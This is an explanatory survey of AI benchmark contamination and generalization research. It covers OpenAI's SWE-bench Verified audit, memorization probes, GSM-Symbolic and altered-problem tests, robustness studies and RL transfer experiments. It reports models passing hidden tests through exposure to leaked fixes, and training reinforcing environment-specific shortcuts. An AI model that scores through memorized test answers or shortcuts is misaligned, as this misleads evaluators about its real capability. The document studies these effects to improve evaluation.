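The best-documented case involves programming agents. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 public Python projects. The agent gets the description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

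Many of the original tasks were faulty. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress. Progress later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how the company investigated the slowdown.

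OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other working solutions. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. The tests for one task covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description. Another 5.1% had other serious faults.

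These percentages apply to tasks chosen because a model struggled with them, so they don't describe the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. An agent that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time. In that range, a higher score may just mean the model is better at meeting unstated requirements.

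That is also why some correct answers made OpenAI suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, but the task description did not ask for a parameter with that name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that `edit_only` might have been added in Django 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

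Here, a correct answer is better evidence of exposure than of capability, because a skilled programmer could write working code and call the parameter any number of things. Suppose that a model without exposure would choose the name `edit_only` once in 100 attempts, and a model that had seen the real fix or the release notes would use it half the time. Passing the test would then multiply the odds of exposure by 50. The written reasoning is further evidence of exposure, because it includes a fact about later versions of Django that the model could not have worked out from the description.

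GPT-5.2 could have known the parameter without memorizing the benchmark, since the release notes are public and a programmer who uses Django every day might know it too. By the standard that Angulo and colleagues propose, this knowledge is legitimate if the claim is that the model can work on Django, but it is contamination if the claim is that the model can repair unfamiliar software from a description.

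To find out how extensive the exposure was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns to get those details from the other model, and it could change its approach after each reply. A second model graded how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

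All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only an identification number, Gemini produced the text-matching rule before and after one fix, along with the correct line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The published example for GPT-5.2 is less striking because a programmer could have worked out half of the fix from the hint GPT-5 gave it. The hint was that the software shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and the fix was a line that stops if the username or the password is missing. OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It did not report what share of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so the audit does not show how many points of any score came from exposure.

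OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July after finding many broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro too, as Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Other developers have also noticed signs of memorization. Anthropic says in a footnote to its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens for memorization flagged some of the tasks in both benchmarks.

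*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a case much like `edit_only`. Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests used, although its instructions gave no vocal ranges. Choir ranges are fairly standard, so general knowledge of music might explain part of this. That knowledge explains another result in the paper less well. Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted one of the hidden rules, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the hidden rule.

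### Evidence against blaming memory

A model that can recite an item may also be able to solve it, and the word-problem study offers some evidence for this. Among the Mistral models, only the largest scored as well on the new problems as on the old ones. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang, Da and colleagues think the model had probably seen the old problems too, but was good enough at arithmetic to do equally well on the new ones.

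Comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar items can also exaggerate the role of memory. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study in which models did far better on programming problems that resembled their training data than on those that didn't, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. But part of such a gap may come from difficulty, because common problems are often easy. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate in the training data.

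If leaked questions were the main reason that scores rise, private tests should stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this difference among 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models, and they measure this with an index:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference

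The index is 0.37 if the difference equals its standard error, and 0.78, which is classed as high, if the difference is half its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. The best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and number of items, with older and smaller tests more saturated.

But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The index also doesn't measure whether the scores are deserved, so a public test saturated by five models that memorized the answers looks the same as a private test saturated by five that can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues also suggest that developers can tune models to a familiar format without seeing the questions. Their result is a good reason not to expect secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful, but it is little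 evidence of how much leaked answers inflate public scores.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot have already seen the answer to an unsolved problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Its proof implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists expect no fast method to exist. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

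This rules out the model having memorized the proof or a paraphrase of it. An old paper might contain an overlooked solution to a less famous problem, but that is very unlikely for a conjecture that specialists had been working on for two decades. Luck doesn't explain the result either. A model could guess whether the conjecture is true and be right half the time, but it could not guess a long proof in which every step has to hold. The model could draw on earlier research, but so could the specialists who hadn't found a proof.

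A single proof is weaker evidence that a capability is broad. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on problems posed by Paul Erdős, including a counterexample, announced in May, to a conjecture he made in 1946. Mathematicians were asking what makes his problems unusual, since success on them might not carry over to the rest of mathematics. The range of problems AI had solved was already widening. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists results from an internal OpenAI model that had solved ten more significant problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned what happens when players repeat a quantum game many times in parallel. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years on that question as a graduate student.

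Together these results are good evidence of an ability that extends across several branches of mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about work such as medical diagnosis, where the right answer may stay in dispute, because experts or a program can check all of these answers. The results also come from particular models with particular computing budgets, and a public model may not match them.

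The success rate is even harder to infer. Ten solved problems would be a 50% success rate if the model had tried 20 and 0.5% if it had tried 2,000, and a list of successes doesn't show how many it tried. To estimate the rate, somebody would have to choose the problems before the model tries them and report every failure. Each problem can also serve as this kind of test only once. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is now public, so a model trained on later data could repeat it.

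## Reworded questions and altered problems

Evaluators can edit old problems instead of waiting for new ones. A surface change alters the wording or layout of a question but not its correct answer. A model that often gets the original right and the edited version wrong probably depends on something unrelated to the problem, such as a familiar phrase. A counterfactual variant alters the problem so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. A model that still gives that answer is probably reciting it. The two designs match the two halves of Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying to do a task.

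### One problem in five versions

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested models on a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Their version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185. The table compares this edit with three others.

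| Version | Correct answer | What a model that fails may have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | |
| Oliver's kiwis become Mei's plums | 190 | The wording of the original |
| Friday's 44 becomes 46 | 196 | The final answer, 190 |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit small | 190 | To use every number in the text |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis were rotten and Oliver threw them away | 185 | To ignore added remarks |

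The last two versions work best as a pair. A model that subtracts every number mentioned late in the problem answers 185 to both, and a model that treats every added remark as irrelevant answers 190 to both, so each gets one right. To get both right, a model has to use the information about the five kiwis. A model that ignores every added remark would get full marks on a benchmark where all the remarks are irrelevant.

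Changing 44 to 46 makes the old answer wrong but leaves the steps the same, so this test can detect a model that memorized the answer, but not one that memorized the steps for this kind of problem. Passing the plum version is even weaker evidence of a general capability, because a model that memorized the original answer may still pass when the question is reworded. In Singh's experiment with leaked answers, most of the gain from exposure remained after the questions were paraphrased.

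### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh's team at Apple took 100 problems from GSM8k, a public set of school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and looked again at any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

Of the 25 models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, 21 did better on the original 100 problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding irrelevant remarks, like the one about small kiwis, lowered them far more. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the score of the small model Phi-3-mini fell by over 65%. The researchers suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and could not do genuine logical reasoning.

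Part of their case was that a model's score varied across sets of 100 new problems, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* objected that chance alone would produce such a spread. If a model has an 82% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.82 × 0.18), or about 3.8 points. Across 50 such sets, the best and worst scores would typically be about 17 points apart, slightly more than the observed spread.

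At least one template also made its problem harder. The original problem was about 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template used between 100 and 500 toys and between 85 and 200 balls, so it could not have produced the original. Using a separate test of how often models make addition errors, ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original's. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark, but one template isn't enough to tell how often the new problems were harder.

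Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked all the templates and found that the numbers were larger overall. They also retested 20 of the open models, fitting a regression to each one:

log-odds of a correct answer = difficulty of the template + b × V + g × L

V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. L is the sum of the numbers' base-10 logarithms, which measures how large they are. The kiwi problem has L = log 44 + log 58 ≈ 3.4, and adding a digit to both numbers would raise it to 5.4. If b is negative, the model does worse on new versions even after the regression adjusts for larger numbers.

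Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop without the L term, and 4 of those drops were no longer significant once it was added. The 8 models had different weaknesses. When Phi-2 could write a short program and have a computer do the arithmetic, its drop disappeared, which suggests that it had set up the problems correctly but miscalculated. Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for the drops in Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B than patterns learned from the training data.

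The result doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because 100 original problems are too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points. The models are also all fairly small, and none is newer than the 2024 study.

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the experiment that had found a large effect from irrelevant remarks, this time with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. Across all 945, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in 2024. But many of the new remarks were arguably relevant. In a problem about basketball scores, for example, one remark was that officials had reviewed three baskets and confirmed them as worth two points instead of three.

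GPT-5.5 then checked the remarks and kept only the 117 it classified as irrelevant, such as a discount on orders of 50 or more when the customer was buying fewer. With these remarks, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. The models included GPT-4o, which had lost 32 points in 2024. Its smaller drop therefore can't be due to a better model and is probably due to the choice of remarks.

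With only 117 problems, though, a real drop of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. The filter may also have removed tempting remarks that were fair. Claude Opus, used as a second checker, kept 36% of the remarks, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, but the drops on its selection were also indistinguishable from zero. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* defends models that subtract the small fruit, arguing that people don't usually mention small fruit for no reason. This argument is reasonable for some of the remarks but weak for the kiwis, because the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and that total includes the small ones.

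### What makes a variant fair

A drop in score is evidence against a general capability only if the altered problem is as difficult as the original. Someone also has to check that the new answer is right and that it is the only reasonable one. The evaluator needs a control to rule out an unrelated obstacle. This can be people or a model attempting the same items, or simpler questions that test the same basic skills.

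Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, come close to meeting these conditions with a simple problem. Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. If she has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. The team changed only the two numbers and kept both at seven or below, so no version needed harder arithmetic than another. In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another.

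The models also answered control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. They did well on these whatever the numbers were. They could therefore read and add the numbers and recognize that Alice is a girl, so a lack of these skills doesn't explain their failures on the main question.

The team also tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but 58.8% on a version of the Alice problem about friends. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94.3% and 0.3% on the same two tests. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview did much better, with averages above 70% and little variation between number pairs, although they may have seen similar problems in training. One reason to suspect this is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released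 a month after the original Alice problem, solved it almost perfectly but failed on a close relative that the team had not yet published. A small Llama model that the team trained on the original problem showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that those models had not learned a consistent method for the problem. But the study uses only a few closely related problems, and Nezhurina and colleagues name this lack of variety as its main limitation. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

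### Typos, padding and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited eight existing benchmarks in ways that should not affect the answers. They added typos, split and merged words, padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrased the questions. A language model checked samples of every kind of edit, and three experts checked samples of the kinds most likely to change the meaning. In 99.8% of the cases they judged, the edited question kept all the information needed to answer it.

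The table shows how many percentage points three models lost under the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures overstate the typical effect because they use the worst edit in each category. Some of the drop is also due to chance, since the lowest of several noisy scores tends to fall below the original even if the edits have no effect. Models had to reply with only the letter of an answer, and GPT-5 had little room to reason. But when Claude Opus 4.5 could reason first, its average drop under three of the word edits shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

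Losses of this size are a practical problem for Claude Opus 4.5, but they are weak evidence that its scores come from memorized wording. A model that falls from 90% to 83.5% because of typos still answers most questions correctly, and a person would lose some points on garbled questions too. Llama 3.1 8B can lose 21.6 points to stray punctuation, which is harder to excuse because the added punctuation leaves every word of the question intact.

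Small drops in score can still change which model comes out ahead. A single edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Many of those changes were minor. Splitting words gave rank correlations of roughly 0.9, compared with 0.94 when two neighbors in a ranking of six swap places. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines changed the order more, giving correlations between 0.63 and 0.67. When a buyer chooses between two models based on a two-point lead, that lead may therefore depend partly on punctuation.

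Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score from whether each answer is right or wrong:

brittleness = variation between versions of the same question ÷ total variation in correctness

The score was around one half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The researchers infer that a model's average score doesn't show how robust it is.

### Robustness follows mastery

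Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They argue that a model that has mastered a task will answer consistently across different wordings of a question, so robustness doesn't need separate attention.

They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from whether a film review is positive to graduate-level science. Each question came in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of random noise (including none) and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. That made 129,600 answers. They scored consistency strictly:

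c_i = 1 if the model gives the same answer to question i in all 24 configurations, and 0 otherwise

consistency = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n) ÷ n

A model with a high score will be somewhat consistent by chance, so the researchers calculated a chance baseline. If a model independently has probability p of being right each time, it is right all 24 times with probability p^24, which is about 0.38 for p = 0.96 and below 0.01 for p = 0.80. On the film reviews, the models scored between 95% and 97%, which gives baselines between 33% and 54%. Their actual consistency was between 81% and 94%. On yes-or-no reading questions, the models beat the baseline by 63 points on average.

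Across all the pairs of models and datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each additional point of performance was associated with about 1.05 more points of consistency. No single type of edit did much damage. The edits seemed to act like random noise, with little effect except on questions that were hard for the model. The same relationship appeared in an existing table-reading benchmark, where the correlation between consistency and performance was 0.91.

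Much of the conflict with *Brittlebench* comes from how the two teams measure robustness. Suppose model A answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly in every version, and the other 5 correctly in half of their versions. Model B answers 50 correctly in every version, 30 incorrectly in every version, and the other 20 correctly in only some versions.

| | Questions on which the model wavers | Average score | Brittleness score |
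|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 100 | 97.5% | 51% |
| Model B | 20 of 100 | 60% | 21% |

Model A is far steadier, but its brittleness score is more than twice as high because there are no questions it always gets wrong, so its results vary little for other reasons. A model can therefore have a brittleness score of one half and still answer 95% of questions the same way every time. Romanou and colleagues similarly attribute high brittleness on benchmarks to models having nearly mastered the content.

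The 92.4% may also overstate how tight the relationship is, because the average scores ran from 45% on the hardest dataset to 97% on the easiest, and even a loose relationship looks tight over such a wide range. Two models with similar scores can differ widely in consistency. On the yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open models from OpenAI, scored within a point of each other, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. Questions in the two easiest datasets also had only two possible answers, which leaves less room for disagreement than ten options would.

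The chance baseline is also easy to beat because it is calculated as if every question were equally hard. A model that has memorized 96 of 100 answers and always gets the other four wrong would score 96% and be perfectly consistent on those 96. Beating 0.38 shows that correct answers cluster on particular questions, but not whether the model worked them out or memorized them.

A model that is consistently wrong also counts as robust. In the table-reading benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B got 4% right on one set of financial questions and had the highest robustness of the 14 models, because its score was nearly always zero and so hardly changed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also limit their claim to mild edits that preserve the meaning, and their experiments used only open models that gave a final answer without showing any reasoning. Within those limits, when a model's answers change under rewording,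 the most likely explanation is that the question is hard for it, rather than that it memorized the original.

### Taking the familiar answer away

A model can recite an answer however the question is paraphrased, so evaluators need questions on which reciting fails. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. This removes the answer that a model may have learned to link to the question, but a model that knows the answer should notice that it is missing.

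Accuracy fell in all 16 models, by 10% to 93%, and several large models scored below chance. A model that had only lost its knowledge would guess and score near chance, so a model that scores below chance must be favoring wrong options, perhaps because it picks whichever one sounds closest to what it remembers. Recent models trained for reasoning lost much less accuracy than the others, but size made no reliable difference.

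Sánchez Salido and colleagues also compared a public benchmark with a private one. Before the edit, the models did slightly better on the private questions, so exposure to the public ones can't have helped much overall. But the edit lowered accuracy more on the public questions, which suggests that the models had partly memorized them. Translating questions between English and Spanish made little difference to accuracy or to the size of the drop.

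Replacing the correct option with "none" makes a question somewhat harder. A test-taker can often answer an ordinary question by picking the least bad option, but here they have to be sure that every other option is wrong. Some models may also avoid "none" as an answer. An evaluator could check for that by adding "none" to questions where it is incorrect. If a model rarely chooses it in either case, the test has mostly measured the model's tendency to avoid that answer.

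An older design changes a rule instead of an option. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues asked language models to add in unfamiliar number bases. In base nine, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 44 + 58 is 113, not 102. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit sums in base ten and much less accurate in most other bases. The team used simpler questions to check that the models understood which base to use. The results are evidence that GPT-4 had learned something more specific than a procedure for adding in any base, but they describe the models of 2023. People who understand addition are also slower and less accurate in base nine, because they have to stop and think about each carry, so part of the drop comes from a lack of practice.

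Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, applied the same idea to competition mathematics. They replaced a real mathematical rule in each problem with an invented one and gave credit only if the model used the invented rule. One problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, so 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. A model with seven billion parameters scored 74.8% on the ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. A model with three billion parameters scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

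In the example with the changed order of operations, the model ignored the new rule and used the normal one. Chen and colleagues go too far in taking this as definitive evidence that it recites knowledge and doesn't reason. A model that only recited would score close to zero on problems that reward only the invented rule, and the larger model got 41.2%. It could follow a strange new rule in many cases but used the familiar one in others. Some of the missing points may also come from difficulty, since the altered problems came from only some of the ordinary ones and an invented rule can make a calculation longer. Both models are small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how the leading models of 2026 would do.

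### Training on the test itself

The same paper asks what it means for a model to succeed on questions that it hasn't seen. The experiments use reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries a problem and gets a reward if its final answer is right. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of each model on a benchmark's official training questions and another copy directly on its test questions. Then they gave both copies the test and calculated the gap:

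gap = (score of the copy trained on the test − score of the copy trained on the training set) ÷ score of the copy trained on the test

On the competition problems, the larger model started at 68.8%. It scored 74.4% after training on the test and 74.8% after training on the training set, so the gap was −0.5%. Across four benchmarks and both model sizes, the gap was never above 1.6%. When the larger model was instead trained to imitate written solutions, the gap on the competition problems was 35%. But imitation also left its scores lower than where they started, so the two methods aren't easy to compare.

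Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen questions no longer measures generalization. On a kinder reading, if practicing on the test questions themselves gives no advantage over practicing on similar ones, the model isn't memorizing much, and what it learns carries over fully to new questions of the same type. A leak of test questions into this sort of training would then distort a score less than a leak of written answers. Neither reading shows how far the learning extends beyond one type of problem.

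The team also trained the model on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from that group. Training raised the score by 17.5 points on the closest problems and by less than one point at the next distance. At the farthest distance, the trained model scored 2.5 points lower than the original, and Chen and colleagues say that training had become harmful. But 2.5 points is two problems out of 80, which could easily be luck. The fall from 17.5 points to less than one is better supported, and it is what we would expect if the model had learned a narrow pattern.

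They also trained a separate copy of the model on each of five difficulty levels, and report that the copies trained on harder problems generalized better. They scored each copy by its average on the four levels it had not trained on. That comparison is unfair, because the copy trained on level 5 was not tested on the hardest level and the copy trained on level 1 was not tested on the easiest. The paper's full results allow a comparison of each copy with the original model on the same four levels.

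| Level used for training | Average on the other four levels | Original model on those four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 78.9% | 77.3% |
| 5 (hardest) | 84.1% | 83.4% |

Most of the apparent advantage of training on hard problems was there before any training. The copy trained on the hardest problems improved least over the original model. A follow-up experiment favored training on hard problems, using a test with equal numbers of problems from every difficulty level, but the team had picked the best version of each copy by its score on that same test.

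### Longer puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, caused an even bigger argument, this time about difficulty. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs but failed completely beyond a certain number. Near that number, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not prevent the failure.

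Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Critics, including Alex Lawsen in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that a model can run out of space to write the moves down. If a move takes about ten tokens (the fragments of text a model writes in), a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for twelve discs but not for thirteen. A failure at fifteen discs therefore gives no evidence of whether the model knows how to solve the puzzle.

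This can't be the whole explanation, because the models were already failing at around ten discs, where the answer would have fitted. But a longer answer also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs without a mistake about 36% of the time. At 99% per move, it almost never does. A small, steady error rate can therefore make the score collapse suddenly, even if the model uses the same method for eight discs and ten. Nezhurina and colleagues make the same criticism and kept their own problems short to avoid it.

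Another of the puzzles did not meet the requirement for a checked answer. It involved ferrying pairs of people across a river without leaving anyone with someone the rules forbid. In the larger versions the boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' failures on these impossible versions as failures of reasoning, although the correct answer was that no solution existed.

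Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen discs, and reported that they could write it. This avoids the need for a very long answer, but it also makes the task easier because a model could have memorized the standard program, which is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. A better test would change a rule of the puzzle, for instance by forbidding direct moves between two of the pegs, and ask for a program that solves the new version. The textbook program would then print illegal moves, and a computer could check the model's program on any number of discs.

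## Success that stays in one environment

When an evaluator rewords or alters a question, the rest of the test usually stays the same, including the instructions, answer format and marking. Much more stays the same in tests of agents. For example, an online shop built for testing has the same page layout, commands and error message on every task. An environment-specific pattern is anything an agent has learned that works because of such features and stops working when they change.

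Unlike memorized answers, a narrow pattern can succeed on new tasks. Suppose an agent always opens the first search result. It may find the right product for hundreds of requests it has never seen, as long as the shop's search engine usually puts the best match first. Changing the requests wouldn't expose the habit, but moving the agent to a shop that lists products in random order would.

| What the agent has learned | Old task, familiar environment | New task, familiar environment | New task, new environment |
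|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| An environment-specific pattern | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| A general capability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A mathematical guarantee about new tasks can be limited to tasks from one source. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) calculated a minimum accuracy for a trained model on new tasks from the same source as its training tasks. They start with the model's score on the training tasks and subtract a penalty, which grows with the amount of information training added to the model and shrinks with the number of training tasks. If training added very little information, the model can't have memorized many answers. In four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy came within 6 to 11% of the measured accuracy, so memorization can't explain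 much of those scores. To find out how the model does on tasks from any other source, an evaluator needs marked tasks from that source.

### Earlier cases in image recognition

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One learned from images taken at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on patients from hospitals in Indiana. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

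About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, would have given an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues also found that a network could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly. That information alone could account for most of the pneumonia network's margin over guessing, though this doesn't prove that the network relied on it.

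In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues called such patterns shortcuts, meaning decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, a network may recognize cows by the grass around them and miss a cow on a beach. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so the shortcut works on both.

In the same year, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found that a good test score may not show which pattern a network has learned. They trained copies of a network that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies scored about the same on ordinary test images, but their scores differed under new conditions, such as pixelated photos or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. They called this underspecification, because the training data and the test don't determine which of several possible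 solutions the developer gets.

Ecologists now have a similar problem when they use neural networks to identify wildlife at new locations. The University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think* quotes two researchers who conclude that the only reliable check is to test a model in the specific place where people will use it. That is sensible for a single camera trap, but a developer can't test an agent in every company that might buy it.

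### How a reward can favor a local habit

Reinforcement learning can strengthen environment-specific patterns because it rewards whatever worked. In one common method, GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successes more likely and the actions in the failures less likely. The calculation doesn't take into account why an attempt succeeded, so if the agent opened the first search result in both successes, training strengthens that habit together with any careful reasoning that came before it.

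A habit can even get more reward than a general method. Suppose picking the first result is right for 80% of requests. Comparing products carefully is right 85% of the time when the agent finishes, but it runs out of steps on a quarter of requests. The careful method therefore succeeds on only about 64% of requests, so training favors the habit. In a shop that shows 20 products in random order, the habit would succeed 5% of the time.

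### Training in one environment and testing in five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how much of this kind of training carries over. They used five text environments:

- **WebShop:** the agent searches for products and buys the one that fits a request.
- **SearchQA:** it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
- **TextCraft:** it makes items from the game Minecraft.
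- **ALFWorld:** it does household chores, such as cleaning or heating an object.
- **BabyAI:** it moves through a grid to find and handle objects.

The team trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using a separate copy of each model for each environment. They then tested every copy in all five environments on tasks outside the training set, with eight attempts per task. The table shows how many points the larger model gained over its score before training.

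| Trained in | Gain there | Average gain in the other four | Best of the other four | Worst of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | +12.2 (BabyAI) | −2.4 (ALFWorld) |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | +18.5 (WebShop) | −9.8 (ALFWorld) |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +11.0 (BabyAI) | +1.0 (SearchQA) |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | +5.9 (BabyAI) | −1.6 (SearchQA) |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | +5.6 (TextCraft) | −18.3 (WebShop) |

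The ALFWorld copy improved from 26.56% to 92.00% in ALFWorld, a gain of 65.44 points. Its score changed by +5.72 points in WebShop, −1.60 in SearchQA, +2.50 in TextCraft and +5.91 in BabyAI. These changes average +3.13 points, about 5% of the gain in ALFWorld.

That percentage is only a rough guide, because a point may be harder to gain in one environment than in another. An alternative is to divide each change by the gain from direct training in the same environment. For WebShop, that is 5.72 ÷ 57.91, or about 10%. The average over the four environments is 8%, which is still very little. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since the TextCraft test has only 100 tasks and the BabyAI test has 90.

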